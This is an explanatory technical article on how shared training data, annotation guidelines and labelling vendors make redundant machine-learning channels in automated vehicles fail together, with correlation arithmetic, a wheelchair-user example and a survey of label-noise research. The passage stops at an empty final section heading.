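# Shared training data, annotation guidelines and labelling vendors as causes of common failure in redundant machine-learning systems

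## What does it mean for redundant models to fail together because of their data?

In safety engineering, redundancy means giving the same job to two or more components so that one can carry on if another fails. Airliners carry several flight computers for this reason. Developers of automated vehicles apply the same idea to machine-learning models. For example, one neural network detects pedestrians in camera images, a second detects them in lidar data (distances measured with laser pulses), and the vehicle brakes if either network detects one. Each model, together with its inputs, is called a channel.

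The second channel helps only when the first is wrong and the second is right. A learned model gets its behaviour from examples and from labels that describe what the examples show. If two models learned from the same recordings, or from labels that followed the same written rules, they may have learned the same mistake, in which case the second would not correct the first.

A coincident failure occurs when all channels are wrong on the same input for any reason, including chance. A common-cause failure occurs when two or more channels fail because of one shared cause. Training data, labelling rules, labelling companies and test sets can all be such causes when channels share them.

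### Why vehicles carry a second channel

In a partly automated car, the driver watches the road all the time, so the system can switch itself off when something breaks. In a highly automated car, the driver may look away for long stretches, so switching off would leave nobody driving. The system has to keep working after a fault, which engineers call fail-operational behaviour. In *Sicherheitsanalysen von Fail-Operational-Systemen für einen Nachweis nach ISO 26262*, a doctoral thesis with a study conducted at BMW, Schmid (2021) treats redundant vehicle control as the basis of any such system.

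The cost of testing gives developers another reason to use redundancy. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) estimated how many labelled camera frames a developer would need to show, by direct statistics alone, that a perception system is much safer than a human driver in German traffic. Under their most favourable assumptions, several of which they acknowledge are ad hoc, the developer would need 1.5 trillion frames. Labelling those would cost about €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's GDP in 2019. Using two channels could reduce the total to about 52 million frames, but the whole saving depends on the channels failing independently. Each channel then has to meet only the square root of the target failure rate, which is one in ten thousand for a target of one in a hundred million.

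For example, a vehicle may have a camera channel and a lidar channel that both detect pedestrians. It brakes when at least one channel reports a pedestrian in its path, so it misses a pedestrian only if both channels do. Annotators labelled the training data for both channels under one annotation guideline, the written rules on what to label and how. The guideline defines a pedestrian as a person standing, walking or running and has no rule for wheelchair users, so most annotators leave them unlabelled. Training treats unlabelled regions as background, so both networks learn from these recordings not to report a person in a wheelchair.

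### What correlated errors cost

Let X₁ be 1 when channel 1 is wrong on an input and 0 when it is right, and let X₂ do the same for channel 2. Suppose each channel is wrong with probability p. The product X₁X₂ equals 1 only when both are wrong, so the probability of a coincident failure is the expected value E[X₁X₂]. The covariance of two variables is, by definition, E[X₁X₂] − E[X₁]E[X₂], and both expected values on the right equal p. Hence

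P(both wrong) = p² + Cov(X₁, X₂).

The error correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. A yes/no variable with probability p has standard deviation √(p(1−p)), so here the product is p(1−p), the covariance is ρp(1−p), and

**P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p).**

Gottschalk and colleagues derive the same expression for channels with unequal error rates. Dividing by p gives the chance that the second channel is wrong when the first already is, p + ρ(1−p), which is perhaps the more telling number. For channels that each err on 1% of inputs:

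| Error correlation ρ | Both channels wrong | Second wrong, given that the first is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 50% |
| 1 | 1% | 100% |

At ρ = 0.1, a correlation that would be considered weak in many fields, both channels fail together eleven times as often as they would if their failures were independent. At ρ = 0.5, adding the second channel only about halves the failure rate of a single model.

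More accurate models do not solve this problem. When p is small, the first term is negligible and the result is close to ρp. Cutting each channel's error rate from 1% to 0.1% reduces the coincident failure rate by a factor of 100 if the errors are independent, but only by a factor of about eleven if ρ stays at 0.1. Gottschalk and colleagues note that redundancy gives its full benefit only if ρ is about as small as p. For ρ = 0.01, a value they regard as rare in nature, they find that the number of test frames rises from 52 million to about 37 billion.

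They also found that proving ρ is low enough would take a developer about as much data as the direct test that redundancy was meant to replace. If that is right, nobody can establish independence at these levels by measurement alone. Much of the case for independence has to come from how the channels were developed, which is why the history of their data matters.

The same paper measured ρ on toy problems. Pairs of small networks that read handwritten letters or classified tiny photographs had error correlations between 0.57 and 0.74. A single network misread about 9% of the letters. At ρ = 0.71, the formula gives a joint error rate of about 6.5%, compared with 0.8% if the two networks' errors were independent. The correlation averaged about 0.25 for networks that each saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, which was the closest the experiment came to using different sensors.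 The paper describes these results as preliminary and says that they do not carry over directly to cameras, lidar and radar. They do not justify using 0.7 in a safety case for a car, but assuming zero also seems hard to justify.

### How one missing rule produces a correlation

The pedestrian example, with invented numbers, shows where a value of ρ can come from. One in every 1,000 pedestrians uses a wheelchair, and both channels miss every wheelchair user. Each channel independently misses 0.9% of the other pedestrians, so its overall error rate is about 1%. Both channels miss the same pedestrian in 0.1% + (0.9%)² ≈ 0.108% of cases, which corresponds to ρ ≈ 0.1.

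So a single gap in the guideline, affecting one pedestrian in a thousand, moves the system from the first row of the table to the third. More than nine in ten of the pedestrians missed by both channels are wheelchair users. Neither channel's average error rate shows this, because it is 1% whether or not the two channels miss the same pedestrians.

Reliability engineers in other industries split failures in much the same way. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022), a paper on control systems in nuclear plants, treats a component's failure probability as the sum of an independent part and a dependent part, and gives each group of components that share something its own factor, beta, for the dependent part. In the wheelchair example, beta is 10% because a tenth of each channel's failures come from the shared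 gap. According to the paper, every common-cause failure requires both a failure cause, here the missing rule, and a coupling factor that lets the cause reach several components, here the single guideline that both channels' labels follow. A developer can remove the cause by adding the rule, or remove the coupling by having two guidelines written separately, provided that they don't both omit wheelchair users.

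Two channels can belong to several such groups at once, such as one for the guideline, one for the labelling company and one for the roads where the recording vehicles drove. Analysts often simplify by treating all components in a group as alike, but the nuclear paper points out that this can hide differences in what the components share.

### Random faults, systematic faults and defects in data

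Safety standards distinguish random hardware faults from systematic faults, and redundancy protects better against the first. A random hardware fault, such as a cracked solder joint or a flipped memory bit, occurs at an unpredictable time. Engineers can assign it a rate, and two copies of a part seldom suffer it at the same moment. A systematic fault follows deterministically from a cause in the design, the manufacturing process or the documentation, so copies of a part share it until that cause is changed. In a dual-core lockstep processor, for example, two cores do the same work as a check on each other, yet a systematic error can affect both, as Semiconductor Engineering's *Dependent Failure Analysis for Safety Critical IP and SoCs* notes.

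A defect in training data behaves like a systematic fault. If the trained model misses a wheelchair user in a recording, it misses the same person every time it runs on that recording, as does every vehicle in the fleet that uses the model. Replacing the hardware does not help. Fixing the fault requires changing the guideline, relabelling the data and retraining the model. Even a label that is wrong by chance has a fixed effect on the trained model, although chance errors in two separate sets of labels need not coincide.

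It is less clear whether the standards would call it a systematic fault. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) assigns systematic and random faults to ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety. It assigns hazards from functional insufficiencies, where nothing has broken but the system is not good enough for the situation, to ISO 21448. ISO/PAS 8800, a newer document on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, complements both. The paper counts bias in training data among the sources of hazard that the older fault-based analysis was not built to handle.

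The missed wheelchair user fits either of the first two headings. The miss could be a systematic fault, because someone mistakenly left a rule out of the guideline during development. It could also be an insufficiency, because the finished detector behaves as it was trained to and no part of it is broken. The classification determines which document applies to the work, but the arithmetic and the need to look for shared causes are the same either way.

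### What ISO 26262 asks of a dependent failure analysis

Under the ISO 26262 definition, reproduced in Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, failures are dependent when the probability that they occur together is not the product of their separate probabilities. For two yes/no events, this means that their correlation, ρ, is not zero. Part 9 of the standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), has a clause on analysing such failures. ISO has listed this part as due for revision since July 2024.

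Schmid describes the analysis as a sequence of six steps:

1. Analyse the logic of the system.
2. Work out which elements have to be independent of each other.
3. Identify the dependencies and coupling factors between them.
4. Assess each one.
5. Derive countermeasures.
6. Document and review the result.

The third step must cover eight topics: random hardware faults, development faults, manufacturing faults, installation faults, servicing faults, environmental factors, failures of shared external resources, and stress and ageing. A gap in a labelling guideline is a development fault, much like an error in a requirements specification.

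An annex to Part 9, which Schmid reprints in part, equates independence with the absence of both common-cause failures and cascading failures. In a cascading failure, the failure of one element causes another to fail. A lidar channel that searched only where the camera channel had already found something would be open to such failures. The annex also sorts coupling factors into classes that analysts can use as checklists for systems, software, hardware or semiconductors. The classes include "Shared Resource" and "Shared Information Input". Some items fit more than one class, and the annex gives the calibration parameters of software as an example. Labels that two channels share could also go under both. The annex is informative, so a company can comply with the standard without using it.

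How much such a checklist catches depends on who wrote its entries. Eclipse S-CORE's *DFA failure initiators*, a list from an open-source automotive software project, includes under shared resources reused software modules, libraries, the operating system, configuration data and allocated memory. All of these are present in the running vehicle. The labelling guideline was used months earlier, possibly at another company, and is not part of the vehicle, so an analyst who traces connections through the vehicle's architecture will not find it. Schmid found that the published procedures contain little about development spread over several firms, which is how labelling is often done.

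### Where two channels meet in the data pipeline

A dependent failure analysis for learned channels therefore has to follow the data from the first planning decision to the final test. It starts with the operational design domain (ODD), which is the stated set of conditions (such as roads, places and traffic) in which the system is meant to work.

| Stage | What two channels can share | What can happen to wheelchair users |
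|---|---|---|
| Choice of ODD | The list of places, conditions and road users | Nobody lists them separately |
| Collection | Recording vehicles, routes, times of day | Few of them appear on the routes |
| Selection | The rule or model that picks recordings for labelling | A search for walking people passes over them |
| Guideline | Classes, definitions, rules for hard cases | No rule covers them |
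| Labelling | Annotators, company, tools, drafting model | Annotators leave them unlabelled |
| Review | Checkers and their checklist | Checkers find no breach of the guideline |
| Training | Starting weights, loss function, the labels themselves | Both networks treat them as background |
| Testing | Test recordings and reference labels | A miss does not count as an error |

Using different sensors does not separate the channels at the top of this table. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, a catalogue of weaknesses, Bosch engineers Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) observe that data from different sensors usually differ in form but often share one ODD distribution. A recording vehicle passes the same number of wheelchair users whether it carries a camera or a lidar, although they look different in the data. The engineers give wheelchair users as an example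 of a group that is scarcer in the data than walking pedestrians, and warn that a detector may be less accurate on rare classes. Electric scooters are a related case, because developers did not foresee them and many detection datasets have no examples.

Shared labels can link the channels' failures even more closely than shared recordings do. Suppose annotators draw one three-dimensional box around each pedestrian in the lidar data, and software projects that box into the camera image. The two channels then have different inputs, but both labels depend on the same human decision. Abrecht and colleagues say that wrong labels may introduce systematic errors into a model, whether the labels come from people or automatic tools. They also doubt that perfect labelling is attainable, partly because annotators work to specifications that other people wrote.

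Separating the channels at one stage does not remove defects introduced at earlier stages. For example, if two labelling teams work from the same guideline, both will lack any rule it omits. Giving each team its own guideline does not recover recordings that a selection rule has already discarded.

Testing is the last stage at which the channels can share data, and the most awkward, because developers score the models against the labels as ground truth. Abrecht and colleagues warn that poor labels can make a network look better or worse than it is. In the invented numbers above, a test set labelled under the same guideline has no labels for wheelchair users, so the scoring doesn't count them as missed. Each channel then shows an error rate of 0.9%, the measured ρ is zero, and the measured coincident miss rate is 0.008% when the true figure is 0.108%. If one of the networks did learn to detect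 wheelchair users, the test would count each detection as a false alarm.

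## Which label errors do separately trained models share?

Separately trained pedestrian detectors tend to share a mistake when the wrong labels in their training data follow a pattern that each can learn. A few accidental labelling errors may hardly affect a detector, because it learns from many thousands of labels. Machine-learning researchers call all wrong labels "label noise", even those that follow a pattern.

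### Three types of label noise

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, sort the noise by what the chance of a wrong label depends on:

- **Symmetric noise:** every item has the same chance of a wrong label, and all the wrong classes are equally likely. An annotator who sometimes hits the wrong key produces roughly this.
- **Class-dependent noise:** the chance depends on the true class. Annotators may label vans as trucks more often than they label buses as trucks, but every van runs the same risk.
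- **Input-dependent noise:** the chance also depends on the item itself. Annotators overlook a distant pedestrian at dusk more often than a near one at noon.

Symmetric noise consists of random label errors, but input-dependent noise can be random or systematic. If one annotator in five overlooks a pedestrian at dusk, a second annotator would probably correct the label. But a second annotator would probably repeat an error made because the guideline has no rule for wheelchair users.

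### Why random flips leave the best classifier unchanged

Suppose a classifier decides whether an image region contains a pedestrian, and chance flips each training label with probability η. Let R be the classifier's true error rate. It disagrees with a label in two situations. Either the label is right and the classifier is wrong, which has probability (1−η)R, or the label is wrong and the classifier is right, which has probability η(1−R). Adding the two gives

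**disagreement with the labels = η + (1 − 2η)R.**

Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, uses this result, which dates from 1988, to explain why learning still works. As long as η is below one half, 1−2η is positive, so the classifier with the lowest true error also disagrees least with the noisy labels. With 20% of labels flipped, a classifier that is wrong on 1% of inputs disagrees with 20.6% of the labels, and one that is wrong on 5% disagrees with 23%. The noise reduces the gap between them from 4 percentage points to 2.4.

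A smaller lead takes more data to detect. In the bound Diochnos derives, the number of examples needed grows as 1/(1−2η)², where η is the fraction of labels flipped at random. Flipping 20% of labels therefore requires about 2.8 times as many labels as clean data, and flipping 40% requires 25 times as many. A developer can compensate for random errors by collecting more labels.

When a labelling rule always mislabels one kind of object, more recordings labelled under that rule only add evidence for the wrong answer. If every wheelchair user in the data is labelled as background and all other labels are right, a classifier that ignores wheelchair users agrees with every label, and one that detects them scores worse on the measure used in training.

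Zhu and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the most likely label differs from the most likely true class on a share ε of inputs, then in a two-class problem no method that uses only the noisy labels can guarantee an excess error below ε/2, however large the dataset. A model that learns to predict the most likely label can have an excess error as high as ε.

The overall rate of wrong labels is therefore a poor measure of the damage. Zhu and colleagues examined human labels for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In the noisiest set, 40% of the labels were wrong, but the researchers estimated that the labels pointed to the wrong class consistently enough to mislead a learner on at most 4% of images. A simple classifier trained on those labels reached 95.7% accuracy, using image features that another network had learned without labels.

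Label noise below one half can still bias a network if the noise rate varies between inputs. Compared with a correct answer, a mistake on a cleanly labelled object adds 1 to the count of disagreements with the training labels, while a mistake on an object whose labels flip 40% of the time adds only 0.2 on average (0.6 − 0.4). A network with limited capacity therefore gains little from learning the noisily labelled object, and the same is true of another network trained on similar labels.

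### Two learners and 21 labels

A simple example shows how these differences affect redundancy. For each kind of object, a learner uses the majority answer among 21 training labels, so it is wrong when at least 11 of those labels are wrong.

| Labels for one kind of object | One learner wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Random 20% flips, two separately labelled sets | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Random 20% flips, one shared label file | 0.001 | 0.001 |
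| Annotators mislabel it 60% of the time, two separate sets | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Annotators always mislabel it, separate or shared | 1 | 1 |

The first row gives the binomial probability of 11 or more flips out of 21, which is 0.00097. If the two sets are labelled separately, their flips are independent, so the chance that both learners are wrong is the square of that, about one in a million. If both learners use the same label file, they count the same 21 labels and reach the same answer, so they are about a thousand times as likely to both be wrong. In a dataset with 1,000 kinds of object, each learner would get about one kind wrong, and with a shared file both would get the same one wrong.

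More labels help only in the first two rows. With 41 labels instead of 21, random flips make a learner wrong about 8 times in a million. In the third row, more labels make the result worse because they reflect the annotators' habit more closely. With 201 labels, each learner is wrong more than 99% of the time.

Real networks that share a label file do not behave identically, since they may start from different weights or use different sensors. Random errors in separate files are also not always independent. The second row is therefore a worst case for sharing a file, and the first row is a best case for using separate files.

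### What networks do with individual wrong labels

Unlike the majority learner, a neural network can also memorise single examples. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) analyses this mathematically for a small two-layer network and finds two stages of training. The network first learns the features that correctly labelled examples share, and ignores the wrong labels. Later it fits the wrong labels too, using details specific to the mislabelled images, and its accuracy on new images declines.

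Memorising a wrong label has a mostly local effect because the memorised details rarely recur. A network that has memorised one pedestrian as background may miss a very similar figure in a similar pose, but this should not make it miss pedestrians in general. An extreme case is a learner that copies the label of the most similar training example. If 20% of the training labels are flipped at random, it is wrong on 20% of inputs. Two such learners are both wrong on 4% of inputs if their labels are flipped independently, but on 20% if they share the labels and measure similarity in the same way. Memorisation is therefore another reason not to share a label file, though a camera network and a lidar network may share fewer of these errors because they may measure similarity differently.

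How much memorising wrong labels harms accuracy depends on the network. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) trained networks on 5,600 correctly labelled pictures of cats and dogs and 1,400 with random labels. The larger deep networks reached their lowest test error only after they had memorised the random labels, and deteriorated less afterwards than the shallow networks. However, Zhu and colleagues found that a standard deep network trained from scratch on CIFAR lost accuracy as label noise increased.

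### Missing boxes, shifted boxes and wrong classes

In object detection, a label consists of a box and a class, and either can be wrong. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) distinguishes missing boxes, misaligned boxes and wrong classes in four datasets.

**Missing boxes** are the most dangerous of these errors for a pedestrian detector, because training treats an unlabelled person as background. If annotators miss 20% of pedestrians at random, four out of five similar people still have a box, so the detector can learn to detect them, though perhaps with less confidence. A network whose scores match the label frequencies would give a clear pedestrian a score of about 0.8, and a system that reacts only above 0.9 would not react. But human omissions are often not random. *Building Blocks for Robust and Effective Semi-Supervised Real-World Object Detection* (2025) notes that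 annotators often fail to label partly hidden objects accurately, especially in crowds. Both channels may then learn to miss a person who steps out from behind a parked van.

Errors in **shifted boxes** average out if they are random. If annotators place the edge of a box with a typical random error of 20 cm, the average over 100 similar boxes is off by only about 2 cm. If they always place it 20 cm too far to the left, the average is off by 20 cm however many boxes there are. *Mitigating the Impact of Prominent Position Shift in Drone-based RGBT Object Detection* (2025) deals with such a case in drones that combine colour and thermal images, where the boxes are out of place for one of the sensors. It points out that earlier noise-robust detectors depend on having many reliable boxes, and this data has none. In a vehicle, a calibration error that displaces lidar boxes when software projects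 them into the camera image would affect only the camera channel's labels. An annotator's habit of drawing boxes too small would affect the labels for both camera and lidar.

Wrong labels do less harm when they are spread across many classes. With ten classes and errors spread evenly over the nine wrong ones (symmetric noise), the true class remains the most common label until 90% of the labels are wrong. If all the errors go to one wrong class, it remains the most common only until 50% are wrong. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) also compares symmetric noise with confusions such as truck for car, and describes the confusions as harder for a model because the wrong labels are plausible.

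Whether label errors are scattered or consistent depends partly on how companies organise annotation. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 specialists in driving data. One said that different people may label the same vehicle as a car, a truck or a van, which would scatter the errors. Another said that annotation teams without feedback repeat their mistakes, which would make the errors consistent.

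Random errors can still reduce accuracy considerably when labels are few. *Building Blocks* used labels for only a tenth of KITTI, a driving dataset, and gave 20% of the labelled objects a random wrong class. The detector's mean average precision, a score that penalises both missed objects and false alarms, fell from 47.2% to 35.9%.

### Experiments with random and systematic errors

Several experiments have compared the two kinds of error directly, most of them in medical imaging, where researchers can start with carefully made labels and deliberately add errors to them.

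In *Label noise in segmentation networks*, Vorontsov and Kadoury (2021) trained networks to outline brain tumours in MRI scans. They removed half of each tumour's outline on average, in different ways. Always removing the left side lowered the networks' accuracy by 5–8%. Removing a randomly sized and placed rectangle, sometimes close to nothing, did not lower it. Shifting every outline by 30 pixels cut the accuracy of three of the four networks by about 53%.

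However, their design probably understates the harm that random errors do. They damaged the labels anew each time a network saw an image, so over many passes the network received an average of many versions, whereas a real label file holds one fixed version. When they permanently swapped outlines between randomly chosen images, the network did worse than if they had thrown those images away.

Islam, Ruijsink and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training*, used 500 ultrasound images of the heart and added label errors to varying proportions of the training images. Random errors gave every heart structure an equal chance of a faulty outline, while systematic errors repeated the same fault, such as labelling heart muscle as part of the left ventricle. Random errors had little effect on the final network. Systematic errors did clearly more damage when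 they made outlines too small or merged structures, but much less when they left part of the ventricle unlabelled. The network coped fairly well with systematic errors in up to half of the images, as the one-half rule would suggest, since the other images were labelled correctly.

The one-half rule does not give complete protection. In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognise dense breast tissue in mammograms. Within one group of patients, they relabelled 30% of those in the second-highest density category from dense to not dense. In one run, the group was a random third of the dataset, which a network could not tell apart from the rest. The share of this group's dense cases that the model detected fell only from 91.6% to 91.0%.

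In another run, the mislabelled group was images from Fujifilm scanners, which a network could recognise perfectly. These made up only 2.7% of the dataset, so far fewer labels were wrong in total, but detection in the Fujifilm images still fell from 92.3% to 75.0%. For the other scanners it changed by less than one percentage point. Stanley and colleagues speculate that the wrong labels pulled the scores of dense Fujifilm images down towards the other class, while the decision threshold depended mostly on the other scanners. *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (2023) had earlier found the same pattern in disease classifiers, with no significant loss where a network could not easily recognise the mislabelled group.

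This result is discouraging for wheelchair users because a wheelchair is easy to recognise, so a detector can learn an error specific to them. Both channels might start missing wheelchair users even if annotators left only a substantial minority of them unlabelled.

A language-model experiment separates the effect of consistent errors from the effect of frequent ones more cleanly. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models on mathematical problems that each appeared with one correct and one wrong solution. In one set of training texts the wrong solutions contained random errors, and in the other they followed one false rule for each type of problem. The largest of the four main models solved 52.8% of test problems when trained on the random errors and 35.5% when trained on the false rules.

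Krestnikov also measured how much probability the models gave to the correct solution, relative to all the wrong ones that the error generator could produce. A model with no preference would give it 50%. The models gave it 59.0% with random errors and 48.8% with the false rule. When the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, models preferred it in 72% of comparisons, rising to 90% when it supplied 80%. However, smaller models showed no preference for the truth on the main dataset even with random errors, and models somewhat preferred the correct answer to one false rule of a different design (55.6% to 44.4%).

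In some experiments, however, random label errors affected models more than non-random ones. *Automated interictal epileptic spike detection from simple and noisy annotations* (2025) found that randomly flipped labels hurt the model more than the same number of annotators' own mistakes in brain recordings. The paper suggests that the annotators' mistakes often resembled true epileptic spikes. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), moving ratings consistently up or down barely affected a model that learned to judge text, whereas random ratings affected it more. A consistent shift preserves the order of the ratings, which was most of what the model needed.

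So systematic errors do not always do more harm to a single model. But two channels can each perform well and still fail together on the few inputs that annotators consistently mislabelled. These experiments all measure harm to individual models, so any conclusion about coincident failures is an inference.

### What noise-robust training and label cleaning can find

Noise-robust training is meant to produce an accurate model from mislabelled data without correcting the labels first. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tests ten such methods on seven medical datasets and distinguishes four approaches. Some methods estimate how often each class is mislabelled as another, some limit the network's ability to memorise, some select the examples that look correctly labelled, and some also replace the suspicious labels with the network's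 own predictions. Performance fell substantially when the noise rate was high or when the noise came from real annotators.

Methods that select clean examples usually rely on the training loss, which measures how far a prediction is from the label. Early in training, a randomly wrong label has a high loss because it contradicts the pattern in similar examples. In Co-Teaching, two networks each pick low-loss examples for the other to learn from. If wheelchair users are consistently labelled as background, those labels form a pattern of their own, so both networks would soon fit them with a low loss and pass the examples to each other as clean.

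When most annotators make the same error, the few correct labels can look like errors. If one careful annotator drew boxes around wheelchair users and the others did not, a network trained mostly on the others' labels would find nothing in those boxes. The procedure in *Confident Learning for Object Detection under Model Constraints* (2026) compares labels with predictions and deletes boxes that it classifies as spurious from the mismatch. It adds missing boxes only where the network is more than 90% confident. In this case it could delete the careful annotator's boxes, and it would not add the ones the others left out.

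Estimating the noise rate has the same weakness. Diochnos notes that when label flips are random, the rate can be found from how often the best classifier disagrees with the labels. But if the labels follow a false rule that can be learned, the classifier that best fits them follows it too, and the estimated noise rate is zero.

In the heart-ultrasound experiment, Islam and colleagues tested a cleaning method that flags images whose training signal fluctuates unusually. When a quarter of the images had random errors, it found 86% to 100% of the faulty labels, depending on the type of error. They then replaced flagged labels with the network's recent predictions and measured the overlap with the original outlines, where 1 is a perfect match. With merged structures in a quarter of the images, the repair raised the overlap from 0.53 to 0.93 if the errors were random, but only from 0.74 to 0.79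 if they were systematic. Outlines that were too small were an exception, because the repair raised the overlap more when those errors were systematic. With systematic errors in half of the images, the overlap rose by no more than 0.03 for any type of error.

The source of label errors matters even at similar noise rates. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) blurred or otherwise degraded images and had a group of classifiers label them. Co-Teaching and DivideMix, two popular methods for training on noisy labels, failed on some of this noise in ways they did not when comparable noise came from unreliable labellers.

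Finding a consistent error generally requires some information from outside the labels. *Learning to Segment from Noisy Annotations* (2023) calls correcting such bias without any reference "almost impossible", but reports that one carefully labelled image was enough to correct the biased outlines in its experiments. The reference has to show the error, so a carefully labelled image with no wheelchair user in it would not help here.

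This limits how much cleaning can help redundant channels. If cleaning halved the independent misses in the earlier wheelchair example, each channel's miss rate would fall from about 1% to 0.55%, but the rate at which both channels miss the same pedestrian would fall only from 0.108% to 0.102%.

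## Do separate annotation teams with one guideline make separate mistakes?

A consistent labelling error is hard to find by examining one dataset, so a developer might pay a second team to label the training data for the second channel. The two teams' accidental mistakes would mostly fall on different items. But if both teams follow the same annotation guideline, mistakes caused by the guideline will appear in both sets of labels.

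### Guideline errors and slips

Suppose the guideline produces a wrong label on a share g of items, whichever team applies it. On the other items each team makes mistakes of its own, called slips here, at a rate e, and the teams' slips are independent of each other. The probability that n teams all mislabel the same item is then

**all n teams wrong = g + (1 − g)eⁿ.**

For g = 1% and e = 2%:

| Teams | All wrong, one shared guideline | All wrong, if errors were independent |
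|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.98% | 2.98% |
| 2 | 1.04% | 0.09% |
| 3 | 1.001% | 0.003% |

Two teams mislabel the same item about 12 times as often as they would if their errors were independent, an error correlation of 0.33. A third team lowers the rate at which all teams mislabel the same item by only 0.04 percentage points, and adding more teams cannot bring it below 1%.

Removing slips, like cleaning labels, leaves the shared errors in place. Halving the slip rate to 1% reduces the joint rate only to 1.01% and raises the correlation to 0.50, whereas halving g instead reduces the joint rate to 0.54%.

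These figures are for labels, and a second team may help the trained networks even less, because random labelling mistakes mostly average out in training anyway.

Assuming that slips are independent is also optimistic, because some items are hard for everyone. Suppose each team slips on 11% of the hardest tenth of items and on 1% of the rest. The average slip rate is still 2%, but both teams slip on 0.13% of the items that the guideline gets right, compared with 0.04% under independence. With a third team, all three would slip on only about 0.013%, so extra teams still help with hard items. They help less if the teams share workers or correct the same model's draft labels, which annotators may trust too readily.

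### Why agreement does not reveal guideline errors

Saeeda and colleagues call labels consistent if different annotators would label an item in the same way, and accurate if the label is right. But one annotation expert linked the two, telling them that when several annotators work on the same data, their outputs should align "to ensure accuracy".

Two teams that follow the same guideline agree on the items it gets wrong. On the other items, if there are two possible labels, the teams disagree only when exactly one of them slips. They therefore disagree on 2(1−g)e(1−e) of all items, where g is the share of items the guideline gets wrong and e is each team's slip rate on the rest. This means agreement rises slightly as the guideline gets worse. With a 2% slip rate, the teams agree on 96.08% of items if the guideline is perfect, 96.12% if it is wrong on 1% of items, and 96.47% if it is wrong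 on 10%.

Cohen's kappa is a common measure of agreement between two annotators, corrected for the agreement they would reach by chance. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. If half of the items are pedestrians and an error in the guideline causes some of them to be labelled as background, kappa is 0.92 when 1% of all items are wrong and 0.93 when 10% are wrong. With a perfect guideline, it is also 0.92.

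A majority vote has the same weakness, because it removes nearly all the slips but none of the guideline errors. With g = 1% and e = 2%, one team is wrong on 2.98% of items, a vote among three teams on 1.12%, and a vote among five on 1.01%.

A more sophisticated way of combining labels is the Dawid–Skene model. As *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) recounts, Dawid and Skene proposed it in 1979 to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers. The model gives each annotator a confusion matrix, a table of how likely the annotator is to choose each label for each true class. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out the two steps that the usual algorithm repeats:

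1. Using the current confusion matrices and class frequencies, calculate how probable each true label is for every item.
2. Using those probabilities, estimate the confusion matrices and class frequencies again.

The result gives careless annotators less weight and can correct for one who habitually labels vans as trucks when the others do not. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* says this result outperforms majority voting when annotators have different error patterns.

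*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) formally states the main assumption, that annotators' answers are independent given the true label. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) adds the assumption that an annotator's answer depends on the item only through its true label. Under these assumptions, annotators would miss a pedestrian in a wheelchair no more often than any other pedestrian, and one team's miss would not make another's more likely. A guideline with no rule for wheelchair users violates both assumptions.

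Suppose three teams each label 98% of pedestrians and 98% of background regions correctly, and all three leave a wheelchair user unlabelled. In the Dawid–Skene calculation, each "background" answer multiplies the odds of background by 0.98/0.02, or 49. If the two classes are equally common, the odds after three answers are 117,649 to 1 in favour of the wrong label. A fourth team with the same guideline would multiply the odds by 49 again.

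An extension called GLAD, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* also describes, adds a number β for how easy each item is, with positive values for easy items. An annotator with ability α labels the item correctly with probability 1/(1 + exp(−αβ)). With two classes, however, if every annotator labels a region "background", two explanations fit the labels equally well. The region may be background with a high β, or it may be a pedestrian with an equally large negative β, which able annotators reliably mislabel.

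### Where guideline errors come from in driving data

The interviews by Saeeda and colleagues suggest that problems with guidelines are common in the car industry. Between October 2024 and April 2025 they interviewed 19 specialists from six companies and four research institutes, and sorted the problems into 18 types. Insufficient guidance was the most frequently mentioned accuracy error, and ambiguous instructions the most frequently mentioned consistency error. These are counts of mentions, so they do not give a value for g.

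Some of the examples would lead every team to the same error. One participant had used a list of object classes from the United States that did not include trams. Any team working from that list would have to leave trams out or put them in another class. Another participant pointed out that nobody can write explicit rules for unforeseen scenarios.

A vague rule, by contrast, can produce inconsistent labels. One participant recalled a project whose guideline did not strictly define which pedestrians were "relevant", and annotators interpreted the word differently. It was also unclear whether a pedestrian on a scooter counted. Comparing the labels at least reveals such disagreement. If the developer then adds a clear rule excluding people on scooters, every team will leave them out and agreement will improve. Better agreement after a guideline revision is therefore weak evidence that the labels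 are more accurate.

Two teams that nominally share a guideline may be working from different versions of it. According to one interviewee, the car maker's requirements may be incomplete or altered by the time they reach the annotators, though a standard template for annotation requirements might reduce this problem. An expert at an annotation company said that the company often revises its customers' guidelines, and that annotators should not have to read 140 pages. Such changes could happen to make some of the teams' mistakes different, but a developer cannot rely on that without knowing which version each team used.

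### What better instructions and checking can change

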